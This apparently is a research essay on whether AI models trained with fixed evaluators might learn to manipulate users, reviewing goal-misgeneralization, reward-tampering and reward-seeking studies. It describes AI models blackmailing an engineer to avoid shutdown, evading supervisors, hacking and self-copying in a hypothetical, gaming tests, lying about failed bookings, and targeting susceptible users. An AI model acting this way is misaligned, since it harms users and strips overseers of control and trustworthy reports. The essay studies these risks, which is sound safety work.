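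Shah and colleagues describe the general problem using "fixed" features, which stay the same throughout training. Their examples include the absence of a major world war and the fact that quantum computers haven't replaced ordinary ones. A learned goal may depend on such a feature without anyone noticing until the feature changes. An evaluator whose standards never change during training would also be a fixed feature.

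The analogy is loose in one respect. In the coin test, researchers moved the coin and then observed what the agent did. An assistant would have to change the evaluator on its own, so the question about users is partly whether it would do so.

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Fixed-evaluator training gives equal reward to goals that differ only in what they imply about influence.
2. Policies trained in this kind of ambiguous situation sometimes adopt the unintended goal and pursue it with skill.
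3. The goals that training is likely to produce include some that make influence useful.
4. A policy with such a goal would use influence once it could.

If all four hold, some assistants will try to change what their users want or believe. The last is the hardest to defend.

### Premise 1: training rewards these goals equally

Plans X and Y illustrated this premise, because the approval policy and the policy that serves present preferences both select X until the user becomes persuadable. The code-checking model that Friedl and colleagues describe is similar.

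But even when the evaluator is fixed, real ratings contain mistakes, and a policy that aims for high ratings can exploit them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training selects motives, gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a reward model's score. If some of the tests are faulty, an agent that cares only about passing the correct ones will get less reward than an agent that also passes the faulty ones and tries to raise the reward model's score. In that case, the approval goal gets more reward than the intended one.

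This objection defeats the premise as worded, but it strengthens the underlying worry and changes the diagnosis from goal misgeneralization to specification gaming. Developers can narrow the gap in reward between the two goals by making the ratings more accurate. They can also try inoculation prompting, which means changing the training instructions to match the behaviour that is actually rewarded. But with a fixed evaluator, even perfect ratings would only make the two goals earn equal reward.

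Training can reward two goals equally and still reward some habits less than others. Suppose an assistant ended each answer by asking the evaluator to lower its standards. If the evaluator were fixed, the request couldn't improve later ratings, and unless it swayed the rating of the current answer, it would only add clutter, so training would tend to remove it. A policy can therefore earn full reward only if it doesn't try to change the evaluator's standards while they are fixed. It might not try because it can tell that trying wouldn't work, or because it has no tendency to try. Training doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of policy, but the first kind, which tracks whether influence is possible, is much more likely to notice when influence starts to work.

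### Premise 2: policies sometimes adopt the unintended goal

The coins, keys and shields all support this premise. But researchers built most of the examples to fail, as Shah and colleagues concede about many of their own. They describe only two of these as found "in the wild", the sphere-visiting agent and InstructGPT, and InstructGPT may not be a case at all. A collection of failures also can't show how often such failures happen, because it leaves out the systems that didn't fail.

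The objection applies to some cases more than others. For the cheese-seeking mouse, Langosco and colleagues altered the training by putting the cheese in the corner. In CoinRun, they trained with the coin where the game's designers had put it and changed only the test, so CoinRun is better evidence that ordinary training can go wrong. They still chose which feature to change, and might have found no failure if they had recoloured the monsters instead.

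People also singled out influence because it looks dangerous. Forecasting from the documented cases would require knowing how often a wrong goal appears when a fixed feature changes, using features chosen before anyone knows the result. Shah and colleagues ask for this kind of estimate, and for a study of how goal misgeneralization changes with model scale. Without such figures, the premise supports only the claim that a wrong goal sometimes appears when a fixed feature changes.

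"Sometimes" is a weak claim, but Langosco and colleagues give a reason to think that many real systems could fail this way. They regard their two preconditions, varied training and a proxy that tracks the intended goal, as easy to meet in almost any real problem. Which goal a system then learns depends mostly on inductive bias, which Shah and colleagues say will typically make one goal much more likely than the other. So the chance of going wrong probably differs widely between assistants. One way of training may produce the proxy goal nearly every time and another hardly ever, and a developer can't tell from the cases collected so far which to expect.

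### Premise 3: the likely goals include some that make influence useful

A policy might influence people because it seeks approval, like Shah and colleagues' programming system, or because, like their scheduler, it seeks something else that a user's decision can block.

Programmers train the programming system by comparing pairs of its code changes, and their choices train a reward model. The system's goal is to get people to click "merge", which looks harmless for a long time because the best way to get clicks is to write useful code. But the system also reads widely on the internet, and it eventually learns that it is a neural network and that its supervisors will shut it down if it does anything catastrophic. So it acts where they can't see, hacking into other computers to run copies of itself, stealing billions of dollars and bribing people to merge its changes regardless of what the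 changes contain.

Shah and colleagues say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules such a catastrophe out. The crime is less relevant here, because a bribe gets the reviewer's click without changing their opinion of the code. But the same goal would also favour a less dramatic plan that needs no hacking, such as persuading reviewers over several months that careful tests are a waste of time, which would count as shaping the evaluator.

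#### Evidence that models learn to follow the grader

There is now some evidence that ordinary training can push a language model towards a goal of this kind. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested whether models do what they believe their grader rewards when somebody else wants the opposite. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents implied the reverse.

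The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the compact style. If the copy that believes graders like it uses it 90% of the time and the other copy 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points toward what the copies believe graders like. The copies need opposite beliefs because documents about compact loops might make any model write more of them just by mentioning them.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from the early snapshots to the late ones. The gaps stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. The pattern also went beyond coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then couldn't finish its task without it. Whether a late snapshot kept its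 promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders reward honesty or finishing the task. This belief had much less effect on an early snapshot.

To check the method, the researchers tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. On the compact-loop test, that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

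This is the best support for the approval route, because nobody designed the o3 run to produce the result. But it is one run of an older model, before any safety training. The models also followed what they took to be the grader's existing preferences, which is very different from trying to change them. They often sided with the grader against the user, and a policy like that might have little reason to change a user whose opinion doesn't affect its reward.

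Motives similar to reward-seeking could matter more for users. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to tests or downplaying problems in their work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes one of them, in which an AI tries to preserve its current tendencies in the version that developers eventually release. If developers tested it by offering a high reward for bad behaviour, a plain reward-seeker would misbehave to get the reward, but this AI would refuse so as not to reveal its motive. An AI that aimed to stay in use might also have a reason to win over ordinary users, including those who never rate anything.

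#### The scheduler

The scheduler learned its goal before the pandemic, when Alice was happy to meet her friends in restaurants. It later misleads her about vaccines only because booking a restaurant now depends on her consent. Almost any goal that a user's decision can block would give a policy the same reason to persuade the user, so this route applies to far more goals than the approval route.

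It also has less to do with fixed-evaluator training. The system could have talked to Alice throughout training, but her wishes had always matched its goal. Training lacked disagreements, which developers could supply fairly easily by including users who turn suggestions down. Varied training would also eliminate many of these goals. The goal "book restaurants" survives when the only user is Alice in 2019, but pursuing it would lose reward once some users wanted picnics.

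A more extreme version would be harder to remove. Shah and colleagues imagine a very knowledgeable AI with an undesired goal, which behaves as intended during training because it knows that its developers may otherwise shut it down. No variety in the training tasks would expose it, as long as it recognized them as training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that a vast number of long-term goals could lead to such behaviour, which makes training more likely to produce one of them. But it adds that the AI has to keep reasoning from its goal to good behaviour, and training may favour policies that don't need this extra reasoning.

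#### Why not the intended goal?

The best objection to this premise is that the intended goal fits the training too. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, gives the case for and against several goals that a future AI agent might acquire, including following the developers' written specification, doing what the developers meant, pursuing reward, and pursuing a proxy that correlated with reward in training. Proxies are plentiful, and experiments and human evolution both suggest that learners pick them up. But Kokotajlo notes that the intended goals would also be decent proxies for reward, and asks why training wouldn't produce one of those instead. Kokotajlo's case against reward as a goal is that people and organisations rarely end up pursuing reinforcement for its own sake, and that it is unclear what such an AI would do when no reinforcement is coming.

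An assistant that had learned to follow its specification would have no reason to manipulate anyone if the specification ruled out manipulation and the assistant interpreted it correctly. Kokotajlo worries that if "always be honest" gets in the way of high ratings, training may favour a looser interpretation that permits true but misleading statements. An assistant could then believe in honesty, in a sense, and still persuade users with selective facts. The premise is only that goals favouring influence are among the likely ones. The o3 result makes that reasonable, though it doesn't show that they are more likely than the intended goal.

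### Premise 4: the policy would use influence once it could

Suppose a policy does have an approval goal and meets a user whose standards it can change. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with the process that delivers its reward. Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

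In a thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and an agent receives it as its reward. The number is always right, so the designers have no problem specifying what they want. The agent has to work out what earns it reward, which might equal the number on the box or the number in the camera's image. Both hypotheses fit everything the agent has observed, because the two numbers have always matched.

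An agent can test which hypothesis is correct by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, because the reward reaches it through the camera, and this refutes the hypothesis that the designers wanted it to hold. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the alternative, that the reward itself was the aim, because any message about what satisfies the designers arrives as a reward. An agent that concludes the reward was the aim does best by controlling what the camera sees and stopping anyone from interfering.

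One of the interviewers asks whether the designers could hold up some paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replies that they would need a signal, such as a button, to tell it so. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees *except when someone presses the button*. This exception makes the unwanted hypothesis more complicated but doesn't refute it, and Cohen would like people to investigate whether enough such complications could stop an agent from considering it.

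The argument rests on six assumptions, and Cohen is fairly open about where they fail.

| What the argument assumes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine can handle |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Agents designed to do otherwise; Cohen has designed one |
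| It doesn't start out heavily biased towards the hypothesis its designers want | Chess, where "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than "a computer on Earth scores my games" |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | Agents that care only about their next few rewards |
| Some course of action would give it control over its reward | Agents sealed off from the world until their task is over |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat the people trying to stop it | Agents that aren't much more capable than people |

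Cohen includes the last two assumptions because the scenario in mind is a takeover of the world. People would switch off an agent they caught tampering on a small scale, so tampering benefits the agent in the long run only if people can't switch it off. Changing a user's standards requires much less than a takeover, since the user may not notice and may be pleased with the result.

Cohen's safety proposal shows how different the two problems are. It seals an agent in a room with its operator and has the agent care only about rewards that arrive before the operator leaves. When an interviewer asks whether the agent might manipulate the operator into rewarding untrue answers, Cohen agrees that it might, but calls this bad but not a disaster because the damage would be limited to the operator's brain. That manipulation is the harm at issue in influence over users, and having the agent care only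 about short-term rewards doesn't prevent it.

The argument depends more on the assumption about bias. A chess program would have to represent Earth before it could form the unwanted hypothesis. An assistant, however, already has to model people in some detail, and "people rate me highly when I help them" isn't obviously simpler than "people rate me highly when they are pleased".

#### Turner's objection

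Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training would not normally produce an agent that cares about reward. The essay's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations in the robot's network that it was using to recognize and grab the rubbish, so it becomes more likely to act the same way in similar situations. Even if the robot later understands what the button does, Turner thinks it has no reason to seize it, because training never strengthened a decision aimed at getting the button pressed. Similarly, nobody would expect a robot trained in a room with blue walls to start pursuing blue walls.

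This view makes exploration very important. Certain learning algorithms have been proven to end up with the policy that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the agent has tried everything. Turner points out that any real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly argues that many current language models probably finish training without some kinds of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never happened to try them. If training strengthens only what has led to reward, training with a fixed evaluator can't have strengthened attempts to change the evaluator's standards.

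In the comments, Paul Christiano replied that once a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to bring reward will outperform simply trying to complete the task, so training will tend to select for reward-seeking. Lukas Finnveden argued that a system trained on human feedback, the case closest to an assistant, can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highest.

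Both replies depend on ratings that differ from what the designers want. According to Christiano, limited exploration could leave an agent aiming at the task rather than the reward only if the two matched perfectly, which is an extremely strong condition. But the first premise, in its cleanest form, assumes perfect ratings, so the premises don't fit together neatly. With perfect ratings, only inductive bias and chance could push the policy towards approval. Flawed ratings do push it that way, but the result is then partly specification gaming, and the coin and cheese experiments are a poorer guide to it because their rewards were correct.

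#### Agents that plan

Turner's essay covers methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. One is PPO, which Langosco and colleagues used to train the CoinRun agent. An agent that plans with a model can predict the effects of an action it has never taken. Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, argued that if an agent can foresee how a reward would change its later behaviour, it can also foresee the reward, and will pursue it unless something else outweighs it.

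Cohen adds that a training algorithm can also use such a model. Evolution had no time to prepare people for sperm banks, so few men treat them as a great opportunity to have descendants. An algorithm with a good model of the world could have simulated sperm banks and trained for them in advance. A policy may likewise have been trained in simulation to use a means that it never tried in reality. This would produce influence only if the model included evaluators who change their minds. Training with fixed evaluators supplies no examples of such evaluators, though the text used to train a language model will include many.

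Model-free training doesn't guarantee a policy without foresight, either. A network with memory can learn to experiment on its own, as the agents in the small sphere world did.

Turner answers that a planner judges the future by the goals it already has. The rubbish robot can predict that pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons, and then the rubbish would stay on the floor, so it leaves the button alone. This is a decent argument against the approval route, but it doesn't rule out influence by the scheduler, which already has its goal and needs only Alice's agreement. Turner also quotes a colleague, Quintin Pope, who says the robot would probably want control over the button to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. An assistant with an odd goal might have a similar reason to influence the people who oversee it, even if it didn't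 care about their approval.

In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner rates the direct pursuit of reward as more likely than Turner did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning starts. Turner still predicts that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a system that puts reward ahead of the task. A commenter there takes an intermediate view, that models like o3 seem to aim at "solving the task" in a sense that includes tampering with the test code. That aim is closer to what earns reward than to what people meant, but the commenter doubts that o3 would take over the reward process itself if it could.

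#### A habit or a valued outcome

Cohen's agent and the CoinRun agent have little in common. Cohen treats goal misgeneralization as a failure to keep considering other possible goals. Training left it unclear whether the agent was supposed to go right or reach the object, so a capable agent would try the more likely option, check the reward and switch if necessary. Cohen expects agents that can't do this to be of limited use. So the argument about tampering concerns agents that question where their reward comes from, unlike most agents in the documented cases.

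Extending the analogy from these cases to influence over users requires a policy that is rigid about its goal but inventive about how to reach it. Such a policy is at least conceivable. Cohen describes a chatbot whose only goal is to hear "perfect, that's great". It never considers another goal, but it remains open to different hypotheses about what might cause it to hear those words.

The permeable wall suggests that the CoinRun agent wasn't inventive in this way. It took the new route through the wall every time, but only because it was already moving right and the route was open.

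One can infer that a habit may carry a policy through a new opening but gives it no reason to look for one. An assistant with a habit of flattery would keep flattering users once their standards could be changed, and might lower those standards by accident. A policy that valued high ratings as an outcome might look for ways to lower users' standards, including ways unlike anything it did in training. This inference rests on one agent in one game, and Langosco and colleagues didn't test it. A modified level could test it by making the end wall solid again and putting the only way past it far back to the left. An agent with a habit of moving right would probably stay pressed against the wall, while an agent that valued being as far right as possible would have a reason to turn around.

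## Differences between game agents and language-model assistants

### A moved coin and a new route to high ratings

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent failed because it kept behaving as it had before. In most of the games, the agent likewise repeats its old behaviour after an object has moved, or when there are more keys and fewer chests, and gets a worse result.

Most of the game agents' failures came from continuing to act as they had in training. An assistant with an approval goal that did the same would mostly keep writing good answers, since these earned it high ratings in training and still do after release. It could also raise its ratings by talking users into lower standards, but it would have to notice that option and try it. This makes influence-seeking less likely than the games suggest.

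But the extra way to get high ratings may not require any new behaviour. An AI running coach might tell people in training that finishing a race is an achievement in itself, because raters find the remark kind. The remark affects one rating when the evaluator is fixed, but it may also lower the target of a runner who comes back every week. The difference is also much less reassuring about a policy that plans how to get high ratings than about one that repeats its habits.

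This difference also makes the usual remedy, more varied training, harder to apply. Once developers suspect that the coin's position matters, they can vary it in training. Shah and colleagues point out that developers often fail to anticipate the relevant variety even in image classification. A new means to a goal is harder to anticipate than a new coin position, since developers have to think of it before the assistant finds it.

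Developers can't prepare for the most serious failures just by anticipating them. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses "dangerous inputs" to mean situations in which an AI could succeed in going rogue. Developers can hardly rehearse these for real, so good behaviour has to carry over from safe inputs. Influence over a user is usually easier to rehearse, because an assistant can try to sway a simulated user or a volunteer at little risk.

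### Persuasive skill that comes from reading

The coin agent learned to jump and dodge from the same reward that gave it its goal, so it was unlikely to develop skills that didn't help it reach the end of a level. A game agent with the wrong goal may therefore be bad at using new opportunities when they appear.

Language-model assistants learn about persuasion before anyone rates their answers. Their training text includes sales pitches, sermons and closing arguments, and a model that predicts such text well has learned a good deal about what persuades people. Fixed-evaluator training doesn't need to teach this skill and can't prevent the model from having already learned it. An assistant could therefore be competent the first time it tries to change a user's standards.

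That makes successful influence more likely, but it doesn't give the assistant a motive to influence users. Prior knowledge can also favour the intended goal. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the habit of answering A, possibly because they could already do the mathematics. An assistant that starts out knowing how to help people may also be less likely to rely on a proxy.

A model can pick up tendencies from text as well as skills. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied this in Google DeepMind's Gemini. They focused on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. They found that removing the examples that show a bad trait, an obvious way to prevent it, often works surprisingly badly.

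Two of the traits Engels and Nanda examined, confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a contrived test, came largely from the teacher model. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data transmit such traits despite the filtering.

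An assistant could acquire a tendency to persuade in the same way, even if training never rewarded persuasion and no training example looked suspicious. The tendency might also be hard to train away, given how long early goals persisted in Brown and Young's agents. This would be imitation rather than goal misgeneralization, though users would hardly notice the difference.

### Norms that an assistant can learn in words

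Trinh and colleagues suspect that the coin agent couldn't even detect the coin, and nobody could have explained to it that the coin was the goal. An assistant, by contrast, knows what manipulation is and why people object to it, and its developers can tell it what they want and why. Of these differences, this is the best reason to expect less influence-seeking than the game cases would lead us to expect.

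*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such teaching works in new situations. Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers mostly attribute this behavior to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that outside such conversations, the model treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do.

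Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and tested it on three dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
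| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on refusals barely helped, although every refusal showed the right behaviour in a situation close to the tests. Training on advice worked far better, even though the advice conversations were much less like the tests, because the model only discusses the user's dilemma and doesn't have to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

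Training on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also cut the rate of blackmail, from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a further experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. However, that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it didn't test what happens when the reward favours harmful behaviour.

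This is encouraging for the question of influence, because no developer can list every way of swaying a user, and a principle might cover the unlisted ones. But the tests involve blatant wrongs such as blackmail. A norm against manipulation helps only if the assistant recognizes manipulation, which is harder when it looks a lot like ordinary advice, such as telling a programmer over several months that careful tests are often a waste of time.

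Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing for another Anthropic team seven months later, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not an experiment, but it comes from people whose job includes investigating what went wrong in these models.

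The two accounts can be reconciled, because Kutasov and colleagues also report a clear case of poor generalization. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on invented dilemmas like the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after the switch to the newer methods. Their positive result is therefore about particular kinds of training and shouldn't be expected from alignment training in general.

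*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some support for optimism. In that study, AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure these failures, and a slow change in somebody's standards is much harder to measure.

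An assistant can also know a norm and find a way around it. In 2026 Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests, which Anthropic had deliberately run without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names motivated reasoning as one of the two alignment problems behind the incidents. An assistant that reasons this way might conclude that a demanding user would be happier with lower standards, and see lowering them as a kindness. The norms still have some value, even though an assistant can reason its way around them.

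 They probably make blatant manipulation a good deal less likely, while their effect on gradual persuasion is still unknown.

### A failure that raises the score

The game agent loses 10 points when it runs past the coin, whereas an assistant that successfully influences a user raises its score. In the earlier example, a user rated plan X at 8 and plan Y at 5, until the assistant persuaded them to rate Y at 10. The assistant's recommendation became 3 points worse by the user's original standards, but its recorded rating rose by 2.

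This blurs the line between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming. Shah and colleagues distinguish the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective that they actually build (such as a reward), and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. Specification gaming comes from a gap between the first two, and goal misgeneralization from a gap between the last two.

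In CoinRun the design objective stays fixed, but when the objective is a user's rating, an assistant can change it by persuading the user. Suppose the assistant recommends Y to a user who would rate Y poorly, then persuades the user to rate it highly. The recommendation goes against the design objective before the persuasion and satisfies it afterwards, but the rating no longer matches what the designers intended. A single act of persuasion can therefore start as goal misgeneralization and end as a misspecified objective. More varied training is a remedy for the first failure, while the second calls for better ratings.

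The higher score also hides the failure. Shah and colleagues recommend monitoring systems after release, and for a coin agent the average score would be enough to reveal the problem. For an assistant, satisfaction scores could suggest success when it has failed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging. She ends up truly satisfied, so her ratings would be sincere and would not reveal the failure.

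Developers would need a measure that the assistant can't influence, such as ratings from judges who have never talked to it. They could also use interpretability tools, which Shah and colleagues suggest might detect a system's knowledge that its behaviour is unwanted, if it has that knowledge. Reading the model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker substitute because, according to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down.

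Further training can then make the problem worse. Developers who train the next version on inflated ratings reward the persuasion, whereas the tree-chopping agent learned restraint from its losses. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward when training encourages it.

They also found a milder problem with learned evaluators. When they used a reward model's scores to choose which answers to the dilemmas to train on, the results were even worse than with the plain refusals. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. An evaluator can therefore be unreliable in a new situation before anyone has tried to influence it.

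Researchers could measure how strongly ratings would favour persuasion. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Applying it to persuasion might reveal that the trait was spreading before this became obvious in conversations.

This feedback loop makes influence-seeking more likely in later versions of an assistant, but it doesn't affect what the assistant does the first time it can influence someone. The loop operates only if the people the assistant influences also supply the ratings for the next round of training, and only if the persuasion works, since clumsy persuasion annoys people. Developers can break the loop by using a separate panel of raters, though they then learn less about what their users want.

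### Influence that people want

After a coin test, anyone can check whether the agent got the coin. There is no such check for unwanted influence, because people often ask questions so that the answers will change their beliefs. For example, an assistant that teaches a student statistics changes her standards for judging arguments. She will start to reject arguments that used to convince her, and she has good reason to welcome the change.

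*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* formalises this difficulty. It calls a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to hold. Bob's case is ambiguous because his original and later preferences favour opposite policies. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and each either permits influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical.

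This complicates judging the assistant by the user's initial preferences, which worked well enough for plans X and Y. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a man named Charlie while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it keeps serving those preferences, it will encourage the patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The paper calls this "reward lock-in".

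Language-model assistants have no clear counterpart to moving the coin in CoinRun, which mostly makes influence-seeking harder to predict. Two people could watch the same conversations and disagree about whether the prediction had come true. Ordinary assistant training also rewards one kind of influence, which has no equivalent in CoinRun. A clear explanation changes the rater's beliefs and earns a good rating, so the assistant gets practice at changing minds and has to generalize correctly about where to stop.

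Still, researchers can recognize bad influence without a complete theory of good influence. The scheduler's falsehood about vaccines, for example, is wrong on almost any view. The paper argues for cautious optimism because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having settled whose preferences count.

Whether an assistant raises or lowers users' standards may also be evidence of its goal. An honest statistics tutor makes the student harder to please, which could lower its later ratings. An assistant with an approval goal would be expected to change people's standards mainly when this makes high ratings easier to get. The test isn't perfect, since a good tutor might also persuade an anxious perfectionist to relax. But if the changes nearly always helped the assistant's ratings, they would be hard to explain as good teaching.

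### Different behaviour in different contexts

"It runs right" is a fairly complete description of the coin agent. The cheese-seeking mouse's behavior was harder to summarize, and assistants vary more than either. In a test by Kutasov and colleagues involving sabotage of cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers about what Claude thinks than about what they themselves think, and this gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

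Small changes to training can affect how behaviour carries over between contexts. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to some of their safety conversations. The tools were of no use for the task, but the model improved somewhat faster on the dilemmas, which did require tool use.

Engels and Nanda mention one possible explanation, the persona selection model, in which training settles what sort of assistant the model should be. Kutasov and colleagues similarly suspect that the model behaves worse when it drifts from the Claude character. If so, an unfamiliar name or an unusual setting might bring out a character with a different attitude toward influencing users.

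Shah and colleagues' definition ties a goal to a setting, and they note that a system therefore has no unique revealed objective. There may be no single answer to whether an assistant seeks influence. The same assistant might behave one way in short, businesslike conversations and another way with a lonely person it has talked to every day for a year.

Inconsistency makes an assistant's behavior harder to predict, but it also rules out some of the worse possibilities. Changing an evaluator's standards over several months requires a plan that persists across conversations, and an assistant that seeks approval only in certain contexts would keep abandoning that plan. A habit of flattery requires no plan, however, and could still push many users slightly in the same direction.

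Behaviour that varies can still be predictable. Mini and colleagues could usually predict the mouse's choice, but only because they had watched it choose in thousands of mazes. A comparable forecast for an assistant would require observing it in many different conversations where it had a real chance to change someone's mind.

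## Experiments that give models a chance they lacked in training

### Short-sighted learners that invested in the future

A recommender system scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. Developers often try to prevent the second by training the system only on the immediate result of each recommendation. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this works. They call an incentive hidden if the learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

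In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and is trained to maximize only the reward for the current round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should defect, so an agent that cooperates is exploiting its effect on future rounds.

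Basic training methods almost always produced agents that defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still trained only on the current round, but agents from large populations often cooperated. A learner that had been cooperating was already collecting the benefits when the comparison came, so the procedure tended to keep and copy it. This happened even when learners were compared after every round, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. Q-learning, a common algorithm, failed even without this selection, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

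The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefits whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level, although populations of ten learners with a comparison after every round still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it caused more change in interests only above 60% accuracy. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

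These learners could affect their future inputs throughout training, and a change in the training procedure started to reward them for it. The simulated users also changed their interests because the researchers had programmed them to. So the experiment doesn't show goal misgeneralization, but it does show that training with a short horizon can still reward a learner for influencing what happens later.

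Developers who choose between versions of an assistant by watching how users respond over several weeks add a similar selection step. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that in such comparisons, a model can raise its average score by leading users to submit prompts it handles well. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones. If the share of easy requests rises from 50% to 80%, its overall success rate rises from 70% to 82%, although it hasn't improved on either kind.

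### Models that could win over the users who rated them

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some or all of whom would reward harmful answers. The models could therefore exploit their evaluators throughout training, which is nearly the opposite of fixed-evaluator training.

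Llama had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the conversations. Within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use and violence in therapy-style chats, and to agree with extreme political views. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, it claimed the booking had gone through.

Most of this behavior involves misleading or flattering a rater. The closest case to shaping the evaluator involved users who asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the simulation and could rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and its conversations lasted only two turns.

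The model also learned to target susceptible users. When only 2% of users in the therapy chats were susceptible, it identified them from notes about their character and behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. In a follow-up, half the users were susceptible and all conversations opened identically, so the model had to infer which users were susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

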